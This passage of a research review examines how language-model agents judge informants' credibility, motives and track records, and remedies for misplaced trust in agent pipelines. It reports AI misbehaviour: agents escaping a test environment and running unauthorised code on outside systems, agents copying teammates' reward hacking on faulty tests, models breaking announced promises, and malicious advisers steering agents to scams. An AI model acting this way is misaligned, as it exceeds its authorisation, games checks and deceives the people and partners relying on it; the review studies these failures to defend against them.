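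But Batra and colleagues stated the record in the prompt instead of letting the models observe it. No published experiment appears to have tested a title against a contrary record that the model observed one outcome at a time. A title might have more influence in that case, since several models in Zhang and colleagues' binder experiment neglected a record until the prompt summarised it.

How long an agent should favor an informant with a title over one with a better record depends on how strongly the title predicts accuracy. Suppose that the title counts as much as ten earlier observations, eight of them right, and that an untitled informant starts with the uniform prior. If the titled informant is then wrong once and the untitled one is right once, their expected accuracies are 73% and 67%, so the agent should still prefer the titled informant. If each gets the same result a second time,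 their expected accuracies are 67% and 75%, and the agent should switch.

The museum protocol includes a case where trusting the title is harder to justify, because the senior curator has been right two times out of eight and the other colleague six. The colleague's expected accuracy is 70%. For the curator's expected accuracy to be as high, a title that implies 80% accuracy would have to carry as much weight as 36 earlier observations.

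## Experiments on stated intent and hidden motives

An informant can know the right answer and still have a reason not to give it. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a theoretical study of people who delegate tasks to AI systems, therefore treats an AI's honesty and ability as separate traits. In the study, the AI earns a reward each time someone delegates to it and must weigh that reward against its future reputation, so a good record can't rule out bad intent.

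An informant or somebody else may tell an agent what the informant intends. Otherwise, the agent may have to infer the intent from incentives, such as a sales commission, or from the informant's conduct alone. Ronfard et al. give the example of a traveller who follows a local guide's advice, ends up in an overpriced tourist shop, and concludes that the shop must be paying the guide, though the guide may just have been wrong.

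### Incentives that the model can see

Children start at around age five to mistrust people whose interests oppose their own, such as opponents in a game, according to *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models also take motives into account.

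In the simplest experiment, two players see pictures of blue and yellow circles and work out how many more are blue than yellow. Player 2's picture is harder to read but has the same answer as Player 1's. Player 2 makes a first guess, then sees either a number Player 1 offers as advice or the answer Player 1 actually gave, which Player 2 has "spied". The rules allow Player 1 to give dishonest advice. As Player 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved their guesses further towards spied answers than towards advice. They also moved them further when the players shared their winnings than when they competed.

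When the models wrote out their reasoning, they moved more than 60% of the way toward Player 1's answer in three of four cases, while people in an earlier study moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for spied answers. The models were not necessarily gullible, because their first guesses were right less than half the time and Player 1 had the easier picture. The shared-winnings game is also an awkward test because both players win a dollar if either is right, so a player gains nothing by copying a partner's answer.

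The next experiment varied motives more finely. In one scenario, a romantic partner, close friend, neighbour or stranger recommends a credit card to the listener and will earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signs up. The model rates the card from 0 to 100 for each of the 16 combinations. In two other scenarios, a doctor recommends a drug and an estate agent recommends a house.

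Wu and colleagues compared these ratings with a rational model from psychology, in which a speaker cares about a weighted sum of two gains:

joint reward = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (entirely selfish) to 1 (entirely altruistic). Suppose a card would cost the listener $20 and earn the speaker $100. If λ is 0.9, the joint reward is −8, so the speaker has no reason to recommend the card. If λ is 0.5, it is +40, so the speaker recommends it anyway. A recommendation from the first speaker is therefore much stronger evidence that the card is reasonably good than one from the second.

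To apply the rational model, Wu and colleagues asked each language model, in separate conversations, how much the speaker cares about the listener and how much the speaker would value the bonus. They fitted the rational model to these answers and measured how closely its predictions correlated with the language model's ratings of the card. The correlation shows whether a language model's ratings are consistent with its own answers about the speaker. It doesn't show whether those answers are right, or whether the language model trusts speakers too much overall, since adding 20 points to every rating would leave the correlation unchanged.

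The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o, between 0.79 and 0.88 for three other large models, and between 0.29 and 0.61 for three small models. It was about 0.7 for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.79 when the model was the listener, but −0.14 when a user described the conversation and asked for the model's opinion. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer reasoning models may not share this weakness.

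The procedure probably made the task easier. A model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, and only the speaker and the bonus changed between questions, which made it obvious what should affect the answer. An agent that meets one salesman once can't make these comparisons.

### Real adverts

Wu and colleagues then tested language models on 300 sponsor messages from YouTube videos, with brand and product names removed. The models rated each product, the value of the deal to the channel, and how much the channel's owner cared about viewers. The table shows the average correlation with the rational model for the three language models tested on both kinds of material. The reminder told the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, including its intentions and incentives.

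| Model | Invented scenarios | Adverts | Adverts with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that other details in the adverts distracted the models. As evidence, they report that correlations were higher for the shortest quarter of messages than for the longest. This held in eight of their twelve comparisons. In each of the other four, at least one correlation is zero to fourteen decimal places, which real ratings would almost never produce, so the fitting probably failed.

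The fall from about 0.9 to 0.1 probably overstates how much vigilance the models lost. In the credit card scenario, the speakers ranged from a romantic partner with no bonus to a stranger with a large one. Every YouTube channel is a stranger with a sponsor, so motives vary much less and can explain less of the variation in ratings. Adverts also describe the product, which a sensible reader would consider but the rational model leaves out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been using such information. Human ratings of the same adverts would help to show how much of the fall is a failure of vigilance. Still, the reminder significantly raised the correlation in 8 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, so the models had not been fully using what they could infer about motives.

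A speaker can also have good intentions, as teachers usually do, and a listener should recognise them. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, adapted Wu and colleagues' three experiments to language teaching and proposed a prompt that makes a language model reason about a teacher's aims. They report that, with this prompt, correlations with the rational model were 0.94 on invented tutors and 0.29 to 0.35 on real lessons, higher than for any model without it.

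The figures for models without the prompt cannot come from the teaching tasks. To three decimal places, all 30 correlations for the ten models on invented tutors match those that Wu and colleagues published for credit cards, drugs and houses, and all 16 figures for GPT-4o and Claude on real lessons match their results for YouTube adverts. The comparison is therefore no evidence that the prompt helps. Chen and colleagues also count it as an improvement when a model gives less weight to a teacher's deliberate correction than to a translation the teacher revealed by accident, even when teacher and student share a goal. A helpful teacher's correction should usually count for at least as much as the accidental translation.

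### Advisers who hide their aims

In the experiments of Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the agent knows neither the adviser's aims nor its incentives. The agent works on one of three kinds of task:

- **Web navigation:** it follows links between real websites to find a safe download of a video game demo, while avoiding viruses (4 tasks).
- **Online shopping:** it picks the best of four real listings for an item, one of which is a scam (10 tasks).
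- **Code merging:** it chooses which of four proposed changes to a program fixes a security flaw. The others don't fix it or introduce new flaws (10 tasks).

At each step, an adviser run by GPT-5 gives the agent a suggestion of one or two sentences. The adviser always has the correct solution. A benevolent adviser argues for it, while a malicious one argues against it or for a bad alternative. Since both have the solution, any difference between their effects comes from their aims, not their competence.

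The table shows the share of tasks each model solved, averaged over the three kinds of task. The last two columns show how the model rated the action the adviser recommended, from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible).

| Model | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser | Rating of malicious advice | Rating of benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% | −0.65 | 0.89 |
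| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% | −0.51 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% | −0.49 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% | −0.17 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% | −0.39 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% | −0.63 | 0.50 |

Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and benevolent advice raised it by 19.9. In online shopping, agents with a malicious adviser solved 22% of tasks, slightly fewer than expected from choosing at random. In an abstract box-pushing puzzle, malicious advice lowered success by only 20 points. Being good at a task did not clearly protect a model from malicious advice.

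Following a stranger's advice is sometimes reasonable. If a fraction q of advisers are benevolent, having an adviser changes an agent's success by 19.9q − 40.6(1 − q) points on average, which is a gain when q is above 67%. Many workplaces would meet that standard, but an open message board might not. The calculation treats every failure as equally bad, although installing a virus does more harm than running out of moves.

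These figures are rough because there were only four web navigation tasks. Each task is worth 25 percentage points, so the largest drop, Claude Opus 4.8's from 75% to 0%, amounts to three tasks. Giving advisers the solution also makes them unusually powerful. A real helper would sometimes be wrong, and a real attacker might not know which option to steer the agent away from.

### Good judgment that goes unused

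The models rated malicious advice −0.47 on average and benevolent advice 0.54, yet they often followed the malicious advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can evaluate a recommended action but don't because they trust the adviser too readily. Zhang and colleagues' binder experiment showed a similar gap between identification and influence.

The averages do not rule out other explanations. A model that usually rates bad actions very low may still rate some of them favourably, and following the adviser in those cases would be an error of judgment. Claude Opus 4.8 rated malicious advice only slightly below zero, so such errors may explain many of its failures. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave bad actions the lowest ratings and lost the least. A more direct test would count how often a model takes an action it has rated as harmful.

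The adviser's argument may also matter more than the model's trust in the adviser. One malicious adviser called the correct code change "a paper shield" and gave technical reasons why attackers could get around it. In the remedy that Robinson and colleagues built on these ratings, the model rates the action without seeing the adviser's message. If the message was also hidden during the ratings in this test, they show only that the model judges well when nobody is arguing with it. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having the adviser recommend an option without reasons, and by presenting the adviser's original reasons without attributing them to anyone.

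The response format might also contribute. The agents had to reply with only a letter or a number, as in the binder experiment, whereas asking for a rating makes the model assess the advice.

Robinson and colleagues did not vary the adviser's track record. An agent choosing a listing or a code change made only one decision, so it could not learn from the adviser's conduct. Web navigation took several steps, but visiting a virus page ended the task.

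### Promises and what follows them

Repeated rounds let an agent compare what others say they will do with what they do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent makes a private plan, announces an action to the group, and then chooses what to do. Afterwards it sees what everyone announced and did, and gives each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short note. The scores and notes go into the prompt for its next plan.

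In one game, the agents are diners who split a bill equally. Each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. An agent always earns more by ordering the expensive meal, but everyone earns 3 points if all order the cheap meal and only 2 if all order the expensive one. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 played together, about 90% of agents in the first round announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, all of them announced the expensive meal and ordered it. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although nobody behaved more generously and everyone still earned 2 points.

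The scores therefore followed whether announcements came true, which is what an agent should track when judging honesty. But the agents ordered expensive meals throughout, so their trust had no visible effect on their orders.

Llama-4-Maverick did badly in groups with other models. A single Llama agent in a group with four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The gap persisted for all ten rounds, so the Llama agent did not learn to protect itself from exploitation. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments and orders a cheap meal when the others announce cheap meals. A simpler explanation is that Llama may order cheap meals whatever the others announce. In their all-Llama groups, nearly every agent announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one.

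A model's honesty also depended on the game. Llama agents broke 10% of their announcements in a game about sharing a fishing lake and 99% in a game about whether to visit a crowded bar, so an agent that learned to trust Llama in the first game would be misled in the second. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes an exchange from another set of repeated games in which Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated. Gemini and GPT-5.5 agents kept their word in other exchanges. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studies broken promises in single-round games and distinguishes them by their effects on the agent and on the group.

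In other experiments, the agent judges a partner by its conduct over many rounds. Negotiating agents usually came to trust the covert saboteur least, though this often did little to improve their deals. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025), a model sends money for ten rounds to a program that returns a fixed percentage, and the amount sent measures its trust. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues examine whether models can learn people's motives from repeated games and use them to predict what those people do next. In both papers, the agent learns about a partner from moves in a game, not from factual claims that prove true or false.

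Fewer experiments of this kind have tested inference from incentives. Wu and colleagues' circle game lasted 20 questions, but nobody told Player 2 which answers were right, so Player 2 had no track record by which to judge the advice. No published experiment appears to give a model an informant with a known incentive to mislead and then tell the model after each round whether the informant did so.

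The same is true of stated honesty. In the sticker game, children heard that an informant was honest or dishonest and then saw her claims turn out wrong and later right. The closest study with language models is by Shi and colleagues, but its agents announce their own future actions, and the experimenters don't control which agents keep their promises.

Such an experiment would be easy to run, and the Beta-Bernoulli formula gives a benchmark for it. Suppose that hearing an informant is honest counts as much as ten earlier claims, eight of them right, and that hearing she is dishonest counts as much as ten with two right. Before the first round, her expected accuracy is 80% or 20%, a difference of 60 points. If she is then wrong five times, these figures fall to 53% and 13%, which are 40 points apart. If she is right the next six times, they rise to 67% and 38%, which are 29 points apart.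 A model that relied only on what it was told about her honesty would keep the 60-point difference throughout, and one that relied only on outcomes would show no difference at any stage.

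## Agent pipelines: the cost of misplaced trust and the remedies tried

In most of the experiments so far, the agent receives reports directly from its informants. In an agent pipeline, the output of a model or tool becomes another model's input. The agent that makes the decision may then be several steps away from the informant whose record matters, and may have no indication that this informant exists.

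### How a pipeline loses a record

Suppose a manufacturer uses three agents to write a weekly briefing on its suppliers. A searcher collects facts from the web, an analyst works out what they imply, and a writer turns the analysis into advice for the purchasing manager. One week, a trade website wrongly reports that a battery supplier has closed one of its two factories. The searcher notes the closure, the analyst concludes that deliveries will halve, and the writer recommends ordering elsewhere. The manager pays another firm a higher price, and two weeks later the original supplier delivers in full.

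The website has made this mistake before. Of the last eight closures it reported, only two happened, so its expected accuracy on closures is 30%. An agent that had seen this record would have contacted the supplier before recommending anything.

The searcher may write only that the factory has closed, without naming the website. The analyst then can't use any information it has about the website, and the claim appears to come from the searcher, which is usually right. The writer may also count the claim twice, because it appears in both the searcher's notes and the analyst's report. If the writer assumes each colleague is right 80% of the time, one report raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 80%, and a second independent report would raise it to 94%. But these two reports aren't independent, because both repeat what the website said.

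A summary can also drop the amount of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), which separates what a model believes from how much evidence supports the belief, includes prompts saying only that most of the observed outcomes were of one kind. An agent's notes might say that a source is "mostly right", which could mean 3 right answers out of 4 or 75 out of 100. The source's expected accuracy would be 67% in the first case and 75% in the second. Two more mistakes would lower these to 50% and 73%, so an agent that kept only the phrase would not know how far to lower its trust.

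Delay causes another loss, because the delivery arrives two weeks after the briefing, when the session in which the agents relied on the website has long ended. A later session can connect the delivery to the website only if one of the agents stored the claim with its source. The manager may also report only expensive mistakes to the pipeline, or may not report the delivery. If the agents only count complaints, a source with 4 mistakes in 200 claims will look worse than one with 2 mistakes in 5.

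Names are also an unreliable way to identify sources. Suppose the searcher was right 90 times out of 100, and the developer then replaces its model with a cheaper one that is right 60% of the time. If the new model gets 12 of its first 20 claims right and the analyst keeps adding to the old record, the analyst will expect 84% accuracy, whereas a fresh record would give 59%. The opposite problem arises when an unreliable source returns under a new name and gets a clean record.

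A later agent could still catch the mistake by examining the claim itself, but *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that it will. Models are especially likely to accept an outside claim that repeats an error they tend to make, so agents running on the same model are poor checks on one another. Even when a model examines a suggested answer and explicitly rejects it, that suggestion can still determine its final answer.

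Marchal and colleagues recommend technical systems that track where information comes from. In the supplier example, each claim could carry the website's name, the date, the version of the model that collected it and a count of the website's past successes. This would preserve the record, but the agents might ignore it or respond to it badly. The Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues tested could name the better source and still ignore its record. Guo and colleagues found that two small models moved further towards a suggested answer when its source was supposedly right 1% of the time than when it was right 5% of the time.

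### Three ways to lose

An agent that trusts other agents too much acts on their mistakes or bad intentions. Robinson and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had turned a piece of shared software into a message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real systems outside the test, but when another wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

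Checking too much also does harm, as in Chen's escape room, where agents died because nobody would volunteer a password. In the supplier pipeline, suppose the searcher passes on 40 claims, of which 2% are wrong, and that each check counts as a loss of 1 and each uncaught mistake as a loss of 20. Accepting everything has an expected loss of 16. Checking everything has a loss of 40, or 80 if the analyst and the writer both do it. It would be better to check only claims from sources with an error rate above 5%.

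Blaming the wrong partner can make both problems worse. Suppose a searcher is right 80% of the time, an analyst is right 95% of the time when its input is right, and a wrong input always produces a wrong conclusion. The analyst's conclusions will be right only 76% of the time. The searcher's errors cause 83% of the failures, but a manager who sees only the conclusions will blame the analyst. The manager might replace it with an analyst from another pipeline whose conclusions are right 81% of the time. But if that pipeline's searcher is right 95% of the time, the new analyst is right only 85% of the time on good inputs, which makes it worse than the one it replaced.

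Zhou and colleagues found that a model answered less accurately with peers than alone when it misjudged which peer was reliable. Qwen 3-8B answered 40 graduate-level science questions with input from one reliable peer and three deceptive ones, after trying to identify the reliable peer from their past answers. It got 75% right in the 16 cases where it chose correctly and 33% right in the 24 cases where it chose a deceptive peer, compared with 53% when it worked alone.

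Agents can also influence one another in ways unrelated to accuracy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In one experiment, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test every time. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. The 70% rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so a handover can remove bad influences as well as useful records.

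### Judging the peers before seeing their answers

Zhou and colleagues try to make a model use its peers' history by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only earlier questions and each peer's answers to them, and writes a profile of the peers. In the second, it sees this profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. The model therefore has to judge the peers before it sees their new answers.

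They also train small models to do this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The model earns one reward for naming the reliable peer in the first stage and another for giving the right final answer in the second. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B after different kinds of training, when one reliable and one unreliable peer give it answers without reasoning.

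| What the model sees | What earns a reward | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | Right final answer | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Everything at once | Right final answer and naming the reliable peer | 62.2% | 55.4% |
| History first, then the new answers | Right final answer | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| History first, then the new answers | Right final answer and naming the reliable peer | 81.1% | 89.2% |

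The extra reward helped only when the model could not see the new answers while judging the peers. When it could see them, Zhou and colleagues explain, it learned to identify the reliable peer from superficial features of those answers and neglected the history. The full method scored 8 points higher in mathematics (only about three questions) and 13.5 points higher in coding than the ordinary training in the first row.

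Larger models did not need the training. In a harder test with one reliable peer and three deceptive ones, Gemini 3 Flash answered 84% of broad knowledge questions correctly when it saw only the peers' current answers. Its accuracy rose to 98% when it first wrote a profile and named the most trustworthy peer. GPT-5-mini improved only from 84% to 88%.

This method assumes that a peer with a good record will keep being right. The next table shows the results on the 40 science questions when that peer was right and when every peer was wrong. The last two columns show the results when Zhou and colleagues also had the model work out its own answer and gave it that answer alongside the peers'.

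| Model | No history, reliable peer right | No history, all wrong | Profile, reliable peer right | Profile, all wrong | Profile and own answer, reliable peer right | Profile and own answer, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 57.5% | 82.5% | 45.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.5% | 72.5% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 100.0% | 55.0% |

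With the profile, Gemini did better when its trusted peer was right and far worse when that peer was wrong. Working alone, it scored 90%. If the other three peers are always wrong, the trusted peer has to be right at least 88% of the time for the profile to be worth using. Also giving Gemini its own answer lowers this threshold to 78%. That seems an easy improvement, because it takes only one more request to the model. However, each percentage in the table is based on only 40 questions.

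### A reliability memory outside the text

A written profile still leaves the model to decide how much the profile should matter. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, instead keep the record as numbers outside the text and use them to change how the model processes its advisers' answers. (The name is short for Bayesian reliability memory.)

In tests, BaRe-Mem's advisers are six small models whose abilities depend heavily on the subject. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, for example, solves 81% of a set of school mathematics problems but answers only 23% of broad knowledge questions correctly. A single score for this adviser would mislead on both subjects, so BaRe-Mem estimates how reliable each adviser is on questions like the current one.

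It does this in five steps:

1. The main model, which has to give the final answer, reads the question with each adviser's answer and with an answer of its own. BaRe-Mem records the model's internal activity as a list of numbers representing the question and another representing each answer.
2. It gives each answer a score, which is the sum of a part for how well that adviser does on similar questions, a part for the content of the answer, and a constant. It converts the score into a probability that the answer is right.
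3. It adjusts the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of the text affects what the model writes next. The most reliable adviser's answer keeps its full weight, and the others lose weight according to how much less reliable they seem.
4. It decides whether the model should consult the advisers at all or give its own answer.
5. When the right answer becomes known, it updates the numbers behind its scores.

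In a simple example, BaRe-Mem scores one adviser on one kind of question, starting from 0 with a prior variance of 1. A right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The first outcome moves the score half of the way towards that value, the second a third and the third a quarter. If the adviser is right twice and then wrong, the score rises to 0.5 and then 0.67, before falling to 0.25. After allowing for uncertainty, the estimated probabilities of a right answer are 66%, 72% and 59%. In this simple case, the Beta-Bernoulli formula gives nearly the same results (67%, 75% and 60%), but BaRe-Mem can also generalise between similar questions.

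The decision to consult depends on four quantities. Let κ be the probability that the model would be right alone, and T the estimated reliability of the best adviser's answer. Let ρ be the model's accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. BaRe-Mem estimates its accuracy with advice as:

accuracy with advice = T × ρ + (1 − T) × (κ − δ)

The model consults if this is at least κ. Suppose the model is right 65% of the time alone and 85% of the time with trustworthy advice, and bad advice lowers its accuracy by 20 points. It should then consult when T is at least 50%. If it were instead right 80% of the time alone, T would have to be at least 80%. BaRe-Mem learns ρ and δ from earlier questions, so it accounts for how well the particular model uses advice.

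Feng and colleagues tested BaRe-Mem by replacing some of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on about 17,400 harder questions from six sets, covering subjects such as science, general knowledge and complex reasoning. The model scored 66.5% on its own.

| Share of answers replaced | Advice without memory | Memory, always consults | Full BaRe-Mem | How often BaRe-Mem consults |
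|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.8% | 75.6% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 72.1% | 72.8% | 83% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 75% | 55.2% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 61% |
| 100% | 50.6% | 54.7% | 68.6% | 21% |

Without BaRe-Mem, advice did more harm than good once a quarter of the answers were misleading. A majority vote among the advisers did far worse, falling from 64.1% to 1.2%. With BaRe-Mem, Qwen3-14B and the five other main models always did better on these questions than each did alone.

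The two parts of BaRe-Mem, weighting advisers by reliability and the option not to consult them, help in different circumstances. When no answers had been replaced, the weighting added 5.8 points and the option not to consult added only 0.5. When all the answers had been replaced, the weighting added 4.1 points and the option not to consult added 13.9. Ranking advisers helps little when they are all wrong, because even the best should be ignored.

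Bad advice did much less harm on easier tasks, such as school mathematics and answering questions about a given passage. On these tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 72.9% alone and 73.2% with entirely misleading advice and no memory. It could presumably check many of the answers itself.

BaRe-Mem is told which answers were right, unlike the version without memory. Part of its advantage therefore comes from this feedback, and a fairer comparison would give both versions the same outcomes. BaRe-Mem may need little feedback, since Feng and colleagues report clear gains when the memory received outcomes for less than 1% of the questions, or fewer than about 170.

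The memory also adapts slowly when an informant's reliability changes. Like a plain count, its estimate doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes, and each outcome moves it less than the one before. In the simple example, the hundredth outcome moves the score only 1/101 of the way toward that outcome. A forgetting factor, which gives older outcomes less weight, would help.

The method's probabilities can also be wrong in absolute terms. When almost every answer from an adviser was wrong, the estimate settled at around 20%, because the method treats outcomes as noisy no matter how many it has seen. In the one-adviser example, the estimate for an adviser who is always wrong approaches 16% rather than zero. This may matter little for ranking advisers, but it would matter for deciding whether an unchecked answer is safe.

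### Choosing which worker to ask

Feng and colleagues also used BaRe-Mem in a team closer to the supplier pipeline. A lead agent answers multi-step questions by giving each step to one of several workers. If a check rejects the worker's report, the lead agent tries the worker that the memory ranks next. The 2,417 questions had 6,404 steps in total.

With a perfect check on every report, BaRe-Mem completed 52% to 55% of the questions, depending on the lead model. The rate was 9 to 11 percentage points lower when the lead agent chose workers without a memory, but only 2 to 5 points lower when it used a simple count of each worker's past successes. A developer who cannot build something like BaRe-Mem could therefore get a useful part of the benefit from such a count.

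The quality of the check mattered more than the choice between BaRe-Mem and the count. When the lead agent checked the reports itself, completion was 12 to 14 points lower than with the perfect check. With Ministral-8B as the lead, completion was slightly lower with its own checks than with no checks (40.8% against 41.6%).

After each step, Feng and colleagues recorded in the memory whether each worker consulted had actually been right, whatever the lead agent had decided. This removed two of the main difficulties of a real pipeline, late outcomes and misplaced blame. If the memory had instead recorded the lead agent's verdicts, a worker whose mistakes the lead agent missed could have built up a good record.

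### Rating the advice without hearing the adviser

Robinson and colleagues' remedy, which needs no outcomes, is a harness: ordinary software that controls what the model sees and combines its replies. At each step, the harness prompts the model three separate times: to extract the action the adviser recommends, to rate that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the adviser's message, and to say what it would do without advice. The adviser's arguments therefore cannot affect the rating or the model's own choice.

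The harness uses the rating v to update λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is:

support for a benevolent adviser: b = (1 + v)/2

P = bλ ÷ [bλ + (1 − b)(1 − λ)]

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ)

Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and the model rates the recommended action −0.6. Then b and P are both 0.2, so λ falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.41. The harness compares λ with τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. If τ is 0.7, the model keeps its own choice. A second rating of −0.6 would lower λ to 0.33.

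The harness raised success from 30.6% to 66.9% (36.4 percentage points) when the advice was malicious, but lowered it from 91.1% to 73.9% (17.2 points) when the advice was benevolent. A simpler remedy, a sentence warning the model that the recommendation might be manipulative, raised success by 18.1 points under malicious advice and lowered it by 15.6 points under benevolent advice.

The formula explains much of the loss. After one rating, λ must be between 0.25 and 0.75. A model with τ at 0.7 will therefore follow an adviser's first suggestion over its own choice only if it rates the suggestion above 0.89. In online shopping and code merging, the adviser makes only one suggestion. When Robinson and colleagues set τ to 0.2, below λ's minimum, the models followed every suggestion in these two tasks. They solved every instance with a benevolent adviser and none with a malicious one.

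So in 20 of the 24 tasks, the harness never used the adviser's track record. It protected the model mainly by separating the rating from the adviser's argument.

With the harness, the models succeeded about as often as they did with no adviser (71.2% of the time). Whether the harness is worth using depends on what share of advisers are benevolent. On these averages, ignoring all advisers is best if fewer than about 61% are benevolent, listening without the harness is best if more than about 68% are, and the harness is best only in between. These thresholds are rough. If a failure under malicious advice could do serious harm, the harness would look better than listening without it, though ignoring the adviser would still be safer.

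The accuracy of the model's ratings limits how well this kind of harness can work. In the box-pushing puzzle, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the simple warning worked better than the harness. The ratings are also likely to be least reliable when the adviser knows something the model does not, which is when advice is most valuable. In the supplier pipeline, for example, an analyst cannot tell from its own knowledge whether a factory closed last week, so it might rate the claim near 0. That would leave λ at 0.5, and an analyst with τ at 0.7 would ignore the report whether or not it was true.

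### What each remedy needs

The remedies depend on different kinds of information, and a pipeline may not have all of them.

| Requirement | Zhou and colleagues' profile | BaRe-Mem | Robinson and colleagues' harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified outcomes | Only to train the model; afterwards it judges old answers itself | Yes, but a small share may be enough | No |
| Stable identities | Yes, throughout the history | Yes, for as long as the memory lasts | Only within a task |
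| Access to the model's internals | Only for training | Yes, both to read its activity and to change its attention | No |
| Main weakness | A trusted peer that is suddenly wrong | An adviser that changes after a long record | Advice that the model cannot evaluate |

BaRe-Mem needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who can only send text to a commercial model cannot use it. That developer could still keep counts in ordinary software and use them to choose which agent to ask, as in the comparison with BaRe-Mem's worker ranking. The profile and the harness also work with text alone, but both rely on the model's judgement instead of outcomes. If an informant shares the model's mistakes, the model will write a favourable profile of it and rate its bad advice highly.

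None of the three can identify a source once the pipeline has lost its name. If the searcher's note left out the website's name, the profile would describe the searcher and BaRe-Mem would update the searcher's record. The harness would rate the claim itself but attribute the rating to whichever agent passed the claim on.

### Learning which sources to trust during training

Training can also store a source's reliability in the model's weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied this in 2023 with Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and gave the model definitions of the aliases, such as that "xyz" means Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as names for two sources.

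In the first stage of training, the model also saw questions and answers about the aliases that agreed with the first source's definitions and contradicted the second's. For instance, if the first source had said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answer to what "xyz" did was "queen". In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases from both sources, with no questions and answers to show which were right.

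Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new aliases. The model answered more accurately when the definition had come from the source that was reliable in the first stage. All the new definitions were correct, so the difference came from how much the model learned from each source. The difference was small but consistent over 20 training runs. It was larger in bigger models, and when the reliable source had been right more often.

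The effect depended on word order, and disappeared on some questions when the person's name did not come last in the definition. When the experimenters asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions from a source it had never seen before than with those from the reliable source. It may therefore have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain the new source's advantage, which reversed when they combined the two stages of training.

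*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that models that process images as well as text have learned to associate real newspapers' names with credibility. The name had about 1.8 times as much influence on the models' judgements as the article's content. They judged an article with obvious warning signs credible under a respected name, and a well-sourced article not credible under a disreputable one. Changing the internal features associated with credibility changed these judgements. However, the models may have learned these reputations from what people write about the newspapers, without any evidence of how often each had been right.

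A model's weights are a poor place to store how well a pipeline's agents perform, because the developer would have to retrain the model whenever an agent improved or had its underlying model replaced. Training is better suited to teaching general habits, such as examining a peer's history before its current answer, which Zhou and colleagues reward.
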